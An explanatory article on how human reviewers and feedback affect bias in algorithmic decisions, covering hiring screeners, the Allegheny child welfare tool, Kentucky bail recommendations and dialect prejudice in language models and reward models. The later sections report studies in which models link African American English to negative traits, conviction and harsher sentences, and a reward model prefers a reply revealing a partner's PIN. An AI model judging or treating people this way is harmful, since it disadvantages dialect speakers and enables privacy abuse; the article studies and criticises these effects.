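Jobindex's recruiters could correct the AI's omissions because they could still find everyone in the database. Many employers use software that removes applicants before a person looks at them. Pymetrics, for example, screened applicants by how they played online games. For each position, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in pymetrics's database.

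*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored for 156 employers. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers typically rejected these. Each position had about 2,400 applications, so nobody could have read them all.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in about 11% of positions. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group in the positions with such gaps, they would have put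 forward another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

A recruiter who reads only the recommended applications can't shortlist any of these people, but one who also reads the others may well shortlist some. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on jobs with fewer applications, where employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

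Employers know that screening software makes such mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 88% agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their CVs don't exactly match the job description.

Individual recruiters may still not check the AI's choices. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. Nearly all felt they controlled the hiring decisions. But one said she didn't need to double-check whom her AI had filtered out, because she trusted it. Another said that once a bot had approved 15% of the candidates, she could "almost blindly" move them to the next stage. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but in both cases the AI had effectively made the decision about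 the people it rejected.

### Changing the reading order instead

Software can also rank all the applicants without rejecting any. AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for university jobs, has built a tool that does this. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the tool by its own developers.

A hiring committee uploads the job advert and the CVs, and the tool suggests an order for reading the CVs. Members then label some CVs as relevant or irrelevant. Once there are three CVs with each label, the tool trains a small model on these labels and reorders the CVs after each new label. It deletes the model when the session ends and never trains on past hiring decisions.

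This design removes one root cause, because the tool can't learn from an earlier committee's prejudices, though it can still learn from the current committee's. If members label women's CVs unfairly, similar CVs may move down the pile. The next committee will start afresh, but it will also lose anything useful the tool learned from this one.

The tool removes most names before scoring. When the developers swapped names on CVs for ones associated with a different gender or ethnicity, the scores changed by about 0.6 points out of 100, close to the effect of changing a phone number. But the tool keeps university names, which may act as proxies for a candidate's background.

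The order of the CVs matters most if the committee stops reading early. In a test with 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant, a committee following the trained tool's order would have found 95% of the relevant candidates after reading 49% of the pile. In an arbitrary order, it would have had to read 95% of the pile. A busy committee might reasonably stop halfway, and the tool would then have filtered out the remaining candidates. The audit did not examine whether the 5% of relevant candidates left unread came mostly from one group. It also involved no human reviewers, so it did not test whether a committee would follow the suggested order.

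The developers also found a problem with a button that suggested which CV to label next. It originally chose the CV the model was least sure about, a common way to make training more efficient. But in simulations, only 22 of the first 120 CVs it chose were relevant. The committee would have had to read 82% of the CVs to find 95% of the relevant candidates, compared with 69% if it had labelled CVs at random and 65% if it had not labelled any. The developers changed the button to suggest CVs from across the range of scores.

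### Sending reviewers only the uncertain cases

Other systems decide most cases automatically and send a person only the ones the model is unsure about. This seems a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it can treat groups differently. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse systems that measure uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives a probability p that someone will repay a loan, the entropy of its prediction is

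H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. At p = 0.9 it is about 0.47. A threshold of 0.88 would pick out predictions with probabilities between about 0.3 and 0.7.

The threshold is the same for everyone, but models' predictions are often less certain for groups with few or incomplete records. Suppose 10% of applicants from a well-represented group fall in the uncertain range, compared with 30% from a smaller group. Members of the smaller group are then three times as likely to be sent to a reviewer. They may wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get.

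Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling these cases when a person makes the final decision. The system can withhold its uncertain predictions, so the reviewer decides without help, or show them with a yellow warning flag. They argue that the flag is easier to defend under British discrimination law, because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer keeps information that may be useful. They have not tested whether the flag leads to better decisions.

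Extra review does not necessarily help the people who receive it. A loan officer may know something the model doesn't and approve someone it would have rejected, but may also treat the flag as a reason to reject someone it would have approved. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most decision-makers' overrides were no better than random or favoured people who already had an advantage.

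The mix of cases can also affect a reviewer's accuracy. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, showed that models tend to pass reviewers the kinds of cases that were rare in the models' training data. They then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures showed smooth galaxies, but only 62% when 90% did. The same happened in reverse when most of the galaxies were not smooth.

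The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a mix of cases, so after giving the same answer many times they start to doubt it. If recruiters react the same way, and a model sends them mostly good candidates from an unfamiliar background, they might reject some just because they have approved so many in a row. This is only a possibility, because nobody in the experiment was judging people. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the cases they receive may be unbalanced.

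Uncertainty is also a poor guide to some of the root causes of unfairness. A model trained on prejudiced hiring decisions may reject a qualified woman with high confidence because the old records consistently show women like her being rejected. Optum's tool could likewise predict with high confidence, and correctly, that a Black patient's care would cost little. A reviewer who receives only uncertain cases will never see these. An employer could look for them by also sending reviewers a random sample of the model's confident rejections, without its scores, and comparing the results by group. Most of those rejections may be right, so the employer would have to accept that many of these reviews won't change the outcome.

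## Child welfare in Pittsburgh and bail in Kentucky: overrides that narrowed or widened a racial gap

Jobindex's recruiters narrowed the gender gap in its recommendations without seeing candidates' gender. Child welfare workers in Pittsburgh, by contrast, can see the race of everyone named in a report. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that these workers more than halved the racial gap an algorithm would have produced on its own. In Kentucky, judges received a recommendation not to set money bail for lower-risk defendants, but overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The two studies measured reviewers against different baselines, which explains much of the contrast between their findings.

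### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. About 13.5% of them are Black, but roughly half of the reports to its child protection service involve a Black child. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. For the remaining reports, mostly about neglect, staff decide whether to send an investigator to the family's home. They send one in a little under half of these cases.

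Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given these staff a risk score. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the tool draws on county records about everyone in the report, including parents, other children and alleged perpetrators. The records cover earlier child welfare reports, court cases, time in jail and contact with other county services, and the tool does not use race as an input.

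The first version of the tool predicted whether the county would receive another report about a child within two years if it did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The tool converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child in the family. The current version has a narrower target, which Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years.

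These targets are proxies for harm to a child. New reports depend on who decides to call, and removals depend on what the agency and the courts decide. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and to overlook it if the child was white. Like police records, the county's data partly reflect who is watched. But poverty also causes maltreatment, according to other research they cite, so a racial gap in risk scores may not all be error.

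A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, then runs the tool. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision. If the foster care score is 18 or more, the tool replaces the number with a notice that the county must investigate. Supervisors can override the notice if they document their reasons, and did so for 21% of the children who received one in the first two years.

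### The tool alone and the tool with workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family the tool labeled high risk, meaning a score of 15 or more. That policy would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap under the workers' decisions was 9 points.

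The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the full analysis rerun on the corrected data. The table gives the corrected figures.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points | White rate divided by Black rate |
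|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 0.74 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 0.86 |

The main finding held after the data were corrected, but the accuracy figures changed. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%, which suggested that narrowing the gap had reduced accuracy. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell from the data which is more accurate.

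A deeper problem is that the measure can count the tool as wrong when nobody has investigated the family. Suppose the tool gives a family a score of 17, but the supervisor decides not to investigate, and the child stays at home. This counts as an error by the tool, although an investigator might have found grounds to remove the child.

The corrected data also weaken the case for the cut-off of 15. Cheng and colleagues chose it partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the workers carried out. In the corrected data, it would lead to investigations of about 59% of Black and white children, compared with 47% under the workers. The original analysis found a smaller racial gap under the workers than under any cut-off from 10 to 20, so the gap was probably smaller under the workers, but how much smaller is less certain.

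The table's first row matters most for judging what the workers did. The racial gap in their decisions was almost the same with the tool as before they had it. They avoided most of the extra disparity the tool would have introduced if it had made the decisions alone, but they removed little of the disparity already in their own decisions.

### How disagreement alone can narrow a gap

Frequent overrides shrink a gap in recommendations even if the reviewer has no idea that the gap exists. Suppose workers reverse a share a of the tool's recommendations to investigate and a share b of its recommendations not to, and that these shares are the same for Black and white families. Then

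gap after review = gap under the tool × (1 − a − b)

If the workers tossed a coin for every family, a and b would both be one half. The gap would disappear, but so would any benefit from the workers' judgement or the tool's.

In the original data, the workers reversed about 33% of the recommendations to investigate and 42% of the others. If they had done this equally often for both groups, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5. It fell only to 9, because their overrides were less favourable to Black families. Of the children the tool would have investigated, workers spared about 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white ones. Of the children it would not have investigated, they investigated about 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white ones. (These rates rest on the paper's totals. Cheng and colleagues print 29.5% as the share of all white children whom workers investigated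 against the tool's advice, but their totals imply about 19%.)

This makes a narrower gap weak evidence that reviewers found and corrected a bias. It does not prove that the workers were prejudiced, because Black children on either side of the cut-off may have had higher scores than the white children on the same side, or more serious allegations against their parents. Better evidence of correction has to come from how reviewers made their decisions.

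### What the workers did with the score

In July 2021, the researchers watched nine caseworkers and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. Several said the score was just one more piece of information. One caseworker recommended investigating a mother of four despite a score of 11, because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, dental problems and an earlier truancy case. One or two of these would not have been enough. Another wanted to dismiss a report that scored 20 because the child was already in custody, so a visit to the home would achieve nothing.

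Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought the tool scored families with long county records too high and families without them too low. They said this was because poor families use public therapists, which shows up in the data, while richer families pay for private ones. The county disputes part of this, pointing out that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families. But a supervisor suggested that other records, such as mental health treatment or crime, could still raise the scores of people on benefits.

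Five caseworkers also tried to account for racial bias in who gets reported. One described a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The caseworker believed the dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white. Others said they ignored race completely, and a supervisor described the smaller racial gap as "not the intention, just the outcome."

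These workers had a plausible theory of what was wrong with the data, and it concerned a root cause, which few reviewers in other studies have identified. But they were interviewed three years after the decisions studied, when the county was using a later version of the tool, so the interviews can only suggest what happened from 2016 to 2018.

### A fault in the scores

A technical fault provides more direct evidence that the overrides were not random. For more than a year after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete family histories. Most of these scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off, and the workers did not know which. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

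Workers caught many scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited the homes did not see the scores. They opened cases for more than half of the families in this range whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Families who should have received a mandatory notice were about equally likely to be investigated whether or not their displayed score was high.

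Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. In most bands, they investigated families with these scores about as often as families with correct scores. The exception was the top of the scale, where they followed 66% of all mandatory notices but only 57% of the mistaken ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still look up the original records, which were correct, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff may lack that experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Lingwei Cheng's study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of colleagues who had done the job without scores.

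However, a calculation error is much easier to catch than a biased record. The workers could compare a low score with a thick file and notice the mistake. If the file is thick because neighbours and doctors report Black families more readily, the score will match the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues also treated the corrected score as the right answer, although it comes from the same records. The workers were weakest at spotting exaggerated risk, which is a little worrying because such records would tend to exaggerate the risk for an over-reported family.

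### Trials in two other counties

The Allegheny studies all use past data, but *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers reviewed reports concerning 4,681 children. For a random selection of households, they could consult a score that predicted removal to foster care within two years. The score did not use race or the current allegation, and it came with no mandatory notice. Teams looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

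Access to the score improved the choice of families to investigate without changing the number of investigations. Children whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, although this estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by a statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations. The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Their notes contained more words about timing and changes in the family, and Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the history, leaving workers more time to consider what was new.

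The estimated effect on the racial gap was large but based on very few children. Without the score, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with below-median risk than a non-Black child with similar risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Across all Black children, the investigation rate fell by 13 percentage points with the score, but this estimate is imprecise.

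A second trial, in Northampton County, covered 4,752 referrals. According to *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, giving supervisors a score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The paper found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

### Do the workers or the tool reduce the gap?

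Cheng and colleagues credit the workers with reducing the tool's racial disparity, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool with reducing disparity in the workers' decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed 79,725 Allegheny reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the racial gap in investigation rates fell from 10.9 percentage points before the tool to about 7.6 afterwards. They estimate that the gap in removals within three months roughly halved. They call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never intended to automate the decisions.

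Both claims can be true, because the tool alone would have had the largest racial gap, the workers alone had a smaller one, and the workers with the tool had the smallest. The Rittenhouse comparison is relevant to a county deciding whether to give its staff a score, and Cheng's is relevant to one considering automating the decision to save money.

The disagreement over how much the tool changed the racial gap is harder to resolve. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, the gap fell by only 0.7 points, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change. Both studies counted individual children and used a much shorter period before the launch than Rittenhouse and colleagues, who counted whole reports. In the longer data, the overall gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool, then widened again, though not to its earlier size. Other changes in the county could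 have affected Black and white families differently over those years, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found no sign that trends were diverging before the launch. Rittenhouse's two coauthors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also helped to build the tool.

Their strongest evidence concerns families with scores of 18 or more, for whom the gap fell by 6 points, or 65%, and stayed lower. Most of these families triggered the mandatory notice, which probably narrowed the gap by leaving workers less discretion. Before the tool, workers had investigated high-scoring white families less often than high-scoring Black families. The notice raised investigation rates for high-scoring families in general, and most for white families. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because more white families were investigated, and Black families in this group gained little protection from intrusion.

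Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the investigations were justified. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the share of reports in which workers declined to investigate and a child entered foster care within six months fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. This suggests that the county missed fewer serious cases. But foster care placement is close to the tool's target, so if placements are biased, this check will not reveal the bias.

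### Did the overrides change the model?

The changes to the tool came from system-level oversight. An independent evaluation helped prompt a second version at the end of 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). The developers' report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), lists changes to the target, the predictors, the rules for using the score and the statistical method. The new version stopped using public assistance records, added birth records and introduced a notice recommending no investigation for some low-scoring families. The published accounts do not describe the county retraining the tool on its workers' overrides.

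Removing public assistance records fits the workers' complaint about poor families, but the sources do not show that the complaint prompted the change. The county kept using other records in which poor families are likely to appear more often, such as jail and court records, so the change may have made little difference to the racial gap.

The workers' decisions still affect the data indirectly. An investigation becomes part of a family's history and can raise its next score. Without one, the county never learns whether an investigator would have found grounds for removal. An override can therefore help or harm a family the next time someone reports it, even though nobody treats the override as a correction. Call screeners also never learn what happened to the families they reviewed, so they can't easily improve with practice.

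Allegheny County still uses the tool in 2026. On its public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services describes the tool as a support for professional judgement. Dalton, a county official, acknowledged to StateScoop that the data contain biases but said such tools help workers make "less biased decisions than gut alone".

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

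When a judge sets money bail, the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. Kentucky has calculated risk scores for defendants since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The Intercept (2020) reports that in 2011, as part of a package to reduce imprisonment, Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to consider a risk assessment. Starting that June, judges also received a default recommendation not to set money bail for lower-risk defendants.

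This allowed Albright, an economist, to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. The scores already existed, so the recommendation added no new information about the defendant. Albright compared cases before and after June 2011, and cases on either side of the score at which the recommendation changed. The recommendation increased the use of lenient bail by 50%, though it should have had no effect if judges cared only about predicting misconduct.

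Albright argues that the recommendation changed the consequences a judge would face for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public may blame the judge. A judge who followed an official recommendation is partly protected from that blame.

At the same level of risk, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarising a 2019 version of the study, report that the racial gap grew after the reform for two reasons. Individual judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges in whiter counties followed it more closely than judges elsewhere. The difference between counties would widen the statewide gap even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

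The racial gap can widen even if Black defendants are better off than before. Suppose judges used to release 30% of low-risk defendants in each group without money bail, and after the reform they released 50% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black ones. Both groups would have gained, but a gap of 10 percentage points would have opened between them.

### The same pattern at equal scores

Two defendants with the same score get the same recommendation, so there is no gap for overrides to shrink. Any racial difference in how often judges override the recommendation creates a disparity. In Pittsburgh, Cheng and colleagues instead compared all Black children with all white children. The tool's recommendations already differed widely between these groups, so frequent overrides could bring the rates closer together.

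When scores were equal, the Pittsburgh workers, like the Kentucky judges, tended to be harsher towards Black people than towards white people. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, before the tool was introduced, workers were 6.4 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child, after accounting for the score, the type of allegation, who made the report and the children's ages. The tool roughly halved this difference. The workers and judges may have had good reasons in some cases, since they had information that the score left out, but neither set of studies shows that this information explains the difference in treatment.

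In Virginia, there were racial disparities both in the risk score used for sentencing and in how judges applied it, according to an abstract in Harvard Data Science Initiative's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). Judges received the scores when sentencing people for felonies and were instructed to use them to reduce the prison population. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, an earlier version of Stevenson and Doleac's study, found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable reduction in imprisonment or improvement in public safety. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they were pursuing other aims. Making judges follow the scores more closely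 would have preserved the disparities in the scores, while giving them more discretion would have left room for disparities in their own decisions.

### Why reviewers' circumstances matter

The Pittsburgh workers had useful information that the model lacked, because they had heard the allegation and could tell when a recent investigation had already dealt with it or the child no longer lived at home. Kentucky's judges also knew details of their cases that were not included in the score. But extra information narrows a racial gap only if reviewers use it in the same way for everyone.

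Many Pittsburgh workers also believed the tool had a specific fault: it overstated the risk for families with long public records. This gave them a reason to override it in ways that would often help Black families. Albright explains the judges' behaviour in terms of blame for mistakes, which would not prompt them to look for bias in the score.

In Pittsburgh, the strongest default was to investigate, so an override spared a family an investigation, whereas Kentucky's default was leniency, so an override meant that a defendant had to pay bail or stay in jail. If reviewers are more suspicious of Black people, a default to investigate can narrow the gap by making them apply the same suspicion to white people. A default to release can narrow it only if reviewers extend the leniency equally. The Pittsburgh default was also harder to override, because a supervisor had to document the reasons.

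Incentives may have mattered too. The public may blame a judge when someone they released commits a crime, but is much less likely to blame one for detaining a person who would have done nothing wrong. Child welfare staff face a similar imbalance because they can be blamed for leaving a child in danger. But each decision in Pittsburgh involves at least two people, and workers often consult coworkers about difficult cases, which Cheng and colleagues suspect reduces the effect of any one person's prejudice. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams.

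The effect of time is less clear. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people rely too heavily on automated advice. In the Colorado trial, the reduction in harm came almost entirely from reports that the teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But the teams spent longer on difficult cases, so this doesn't show that more time would have improved their other decisions. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and the child welfare and court systems differ in many other ways.

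An agency can check its own overrides without resolving these questions. At each score, it would need to compare how often reviewers override the recommendation in each direction for each group, then read a sample of the files to see whether the reasons are sound. Comparing only the overall gap before and after review would miss the problem Albright found, because reviewers can narrow that gap while treating people with the same score differently.

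## Language models trained on human ratings, and prejudice against dialect

In Pittsburgh, overrides changed decisions about families but had no known direct effect on the model. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect human judgements to change the model. People compare the model's replies, and further training makes it produce more of the kind they preferred. Human judgement therefore has a better chance of affecting a root cause here than in any of the earlier cases.

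### From web text to human ratings

The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The lower the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, the larger the penalty it receives. In this way the model learns grammar and facts, along with the associations that web users make between how people write and what they are like.

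A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers next collect ratings. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, describe the usual procedure, in which annotators see a prompt with two possible replies and choose the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). A standard method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

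P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and 88% if the first is 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The reward model can then score far more replies than people could read. The developers adjust the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

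new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here β sets how much the scores count, and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all replies to the prompt add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a rude reply 80% of the time and a polite one 20% of the time, and the polite reply scores 2 points higher. With β = 1, the polite reply's probability rises to 65%.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers take a shortcut and train the language model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. Either way, a rater looks at one prompt at a time, much as a case reviewer looks at one case at a time, but the rater's choice also affects how the model later replies to other people.

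### Matched texts in two dialects

One way to test whether this training removes prejudice is to give a model two texts that differ only in dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using African American English (also called African American Vernacular English or African American Language). Many Black Americans speak this dialect, which has its own consistent grammar. One pair of texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up" in standard American English. None of the prompts mentioned the speaker's race.

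The researchers tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English paired with standard English translations, so any consistent difference in the results should come from the dialect. They got similar results overall with unpaired tweets, which differ in topic as real people's writing does.

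The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Across all the models, the associations were more negative than any that Americans had expressed about African Americans in surveys going back to 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than psychologist or economist.

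In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show that the associations can affect a decision, but they don't measure how large the effect would be in a real one, because no court would try anyone this way.

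Questions that openly mentioned African Americans produced very different answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two of these models trained on human feedback, gave entirely positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". To estimate the effect of this feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

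| What the prompt contained | GPT-3, without feedback | GPT-3.5, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| An open mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| A text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the small change in the second could easily be chance. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in more than the feedback. Increasing model size did not help either. Larger models predicted text in African American English better than smaller ones did, but linked the dialect more strongly to negative stereotypes.

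### Why the raters missed it

Suppose two people describe themselves in the same way but in different dialects, and ask a chatbot for career ideas. It suggests cook or security guard to the first person and psychologist or economist to the second. One rater sees the first prompt with two versions of the reply and picks the clearer one. Another rater does the same for the second prompt. Neither has any reason to object, since cook and psychologist are both reasonable suggestions on their own, and nobody compares the replies to the two prompts.

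The reward model's formula also compares only replies to the same prompt x, so the ratings indicate only which reply suits that prompt better. The disparity is between replies to two different prompts, which the formula does not compare. Ratings might still narrow the disparity by accident, for example if raters preferred more ambitious suggestions for everyone.

An openly racist reply is much easier to deal with, because a rater can recognise it without seeing any other prompt. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that people generally know about overt racism, so developers filter it out of the training text and raters reject it. Fewer people know about prejudice against a dialect. The web text used in pretraining contains plenty of it, including parodies of Black speakers, and common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

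### Tests of newer models

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still show the problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call a text professional, or its writer educated or hireable, when it was in African American English. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had particularly large gaps.

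| Judgement | Average change in "yes" answers for African American English, 19 models | Llama 4 Maverick, standard English | Llama 4 Maverick, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 96.1% | 0.4% |
| Hireable | −31 points | 80.8% | 54.3% |

Llama 4 Maverick associated the writers with drug use in 27% of cases when they used African American English, compared with 0.4% when they used standard English. For prison, the figures were 22% and zero. A low rating for professional tone could reflect only other people's prejudice, since the question arguably asks how a typical employer would react, but that does not explain the associations with drug use and prison.

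In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, the reverse of what studies of human employers have found. The average difference was about 3 percentage points for Black names and 8 for Arab names. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to check, since anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the scores. This explanation is plausible, but Törnberg tested finished models, so the results don't show which part of their training caused the reversal.

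The dialect gaps may be somewhat inflated, because each of Törnberg's requests contained ten texts, usually in a mixture of both dialects. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model they call GPT-4.0-mini to rate matched tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, most of the differences were small to moderate. When they rated both versions together, DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%, and the gaps generally grew for the other two as well. Some other Llama models did not show this increase. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants against one another is also using side-by-side comparison, which tended to produce larger gaps.

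Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the side-by-side gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports a similar effect with seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. All the models tested were biased against dialect speakers, and more so when the prompt said that the person spoke a dialect. Both studies present this as contradicting earlier work, but Hofmann and colleagues' open-ended questions mentioned a racial group, not a dialect. Developers may have trained their models to answer carefully when a prompt mentions race without doing the same for dialects.

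Speakers of African American English also get less accurate help. For *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, in both dialects. Every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions. The accuracy of nine smaller open models fell by 3.1 percentage points, more than when Elle translated the problems into other languages or scrambled some of their letters.

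### What the reward models had learned

The reward model is the part of this process that most directly represents the raters. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with one reply marked as better. They used software to translate the prompts and replies into African American English, then checked how often each model still gave the better reply the higher score. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

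Some of the mistakes concerned safety. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In standard English, a reward model correctly preferred the reply that refused, but in African American English it preferred the one that gave a PIN. Mire and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because the datasets used to train reward models contain very little African American English.

All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to replies in standard English, even when the prompt was in African American English. A language model trained on those scores would learn to answer in standard English whatever dialect the user wrote in. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models tended to prefer a standard English continuation after a text in African American English, which is consistent with this effect.

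Answering in standard English is less clearly a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites other research in which Black users found it hurtful when a model corrected their language, and wanted to choose when the model used the dialect. A user may reasonably want an answer in standard English but not want a model to rewrite their own message.

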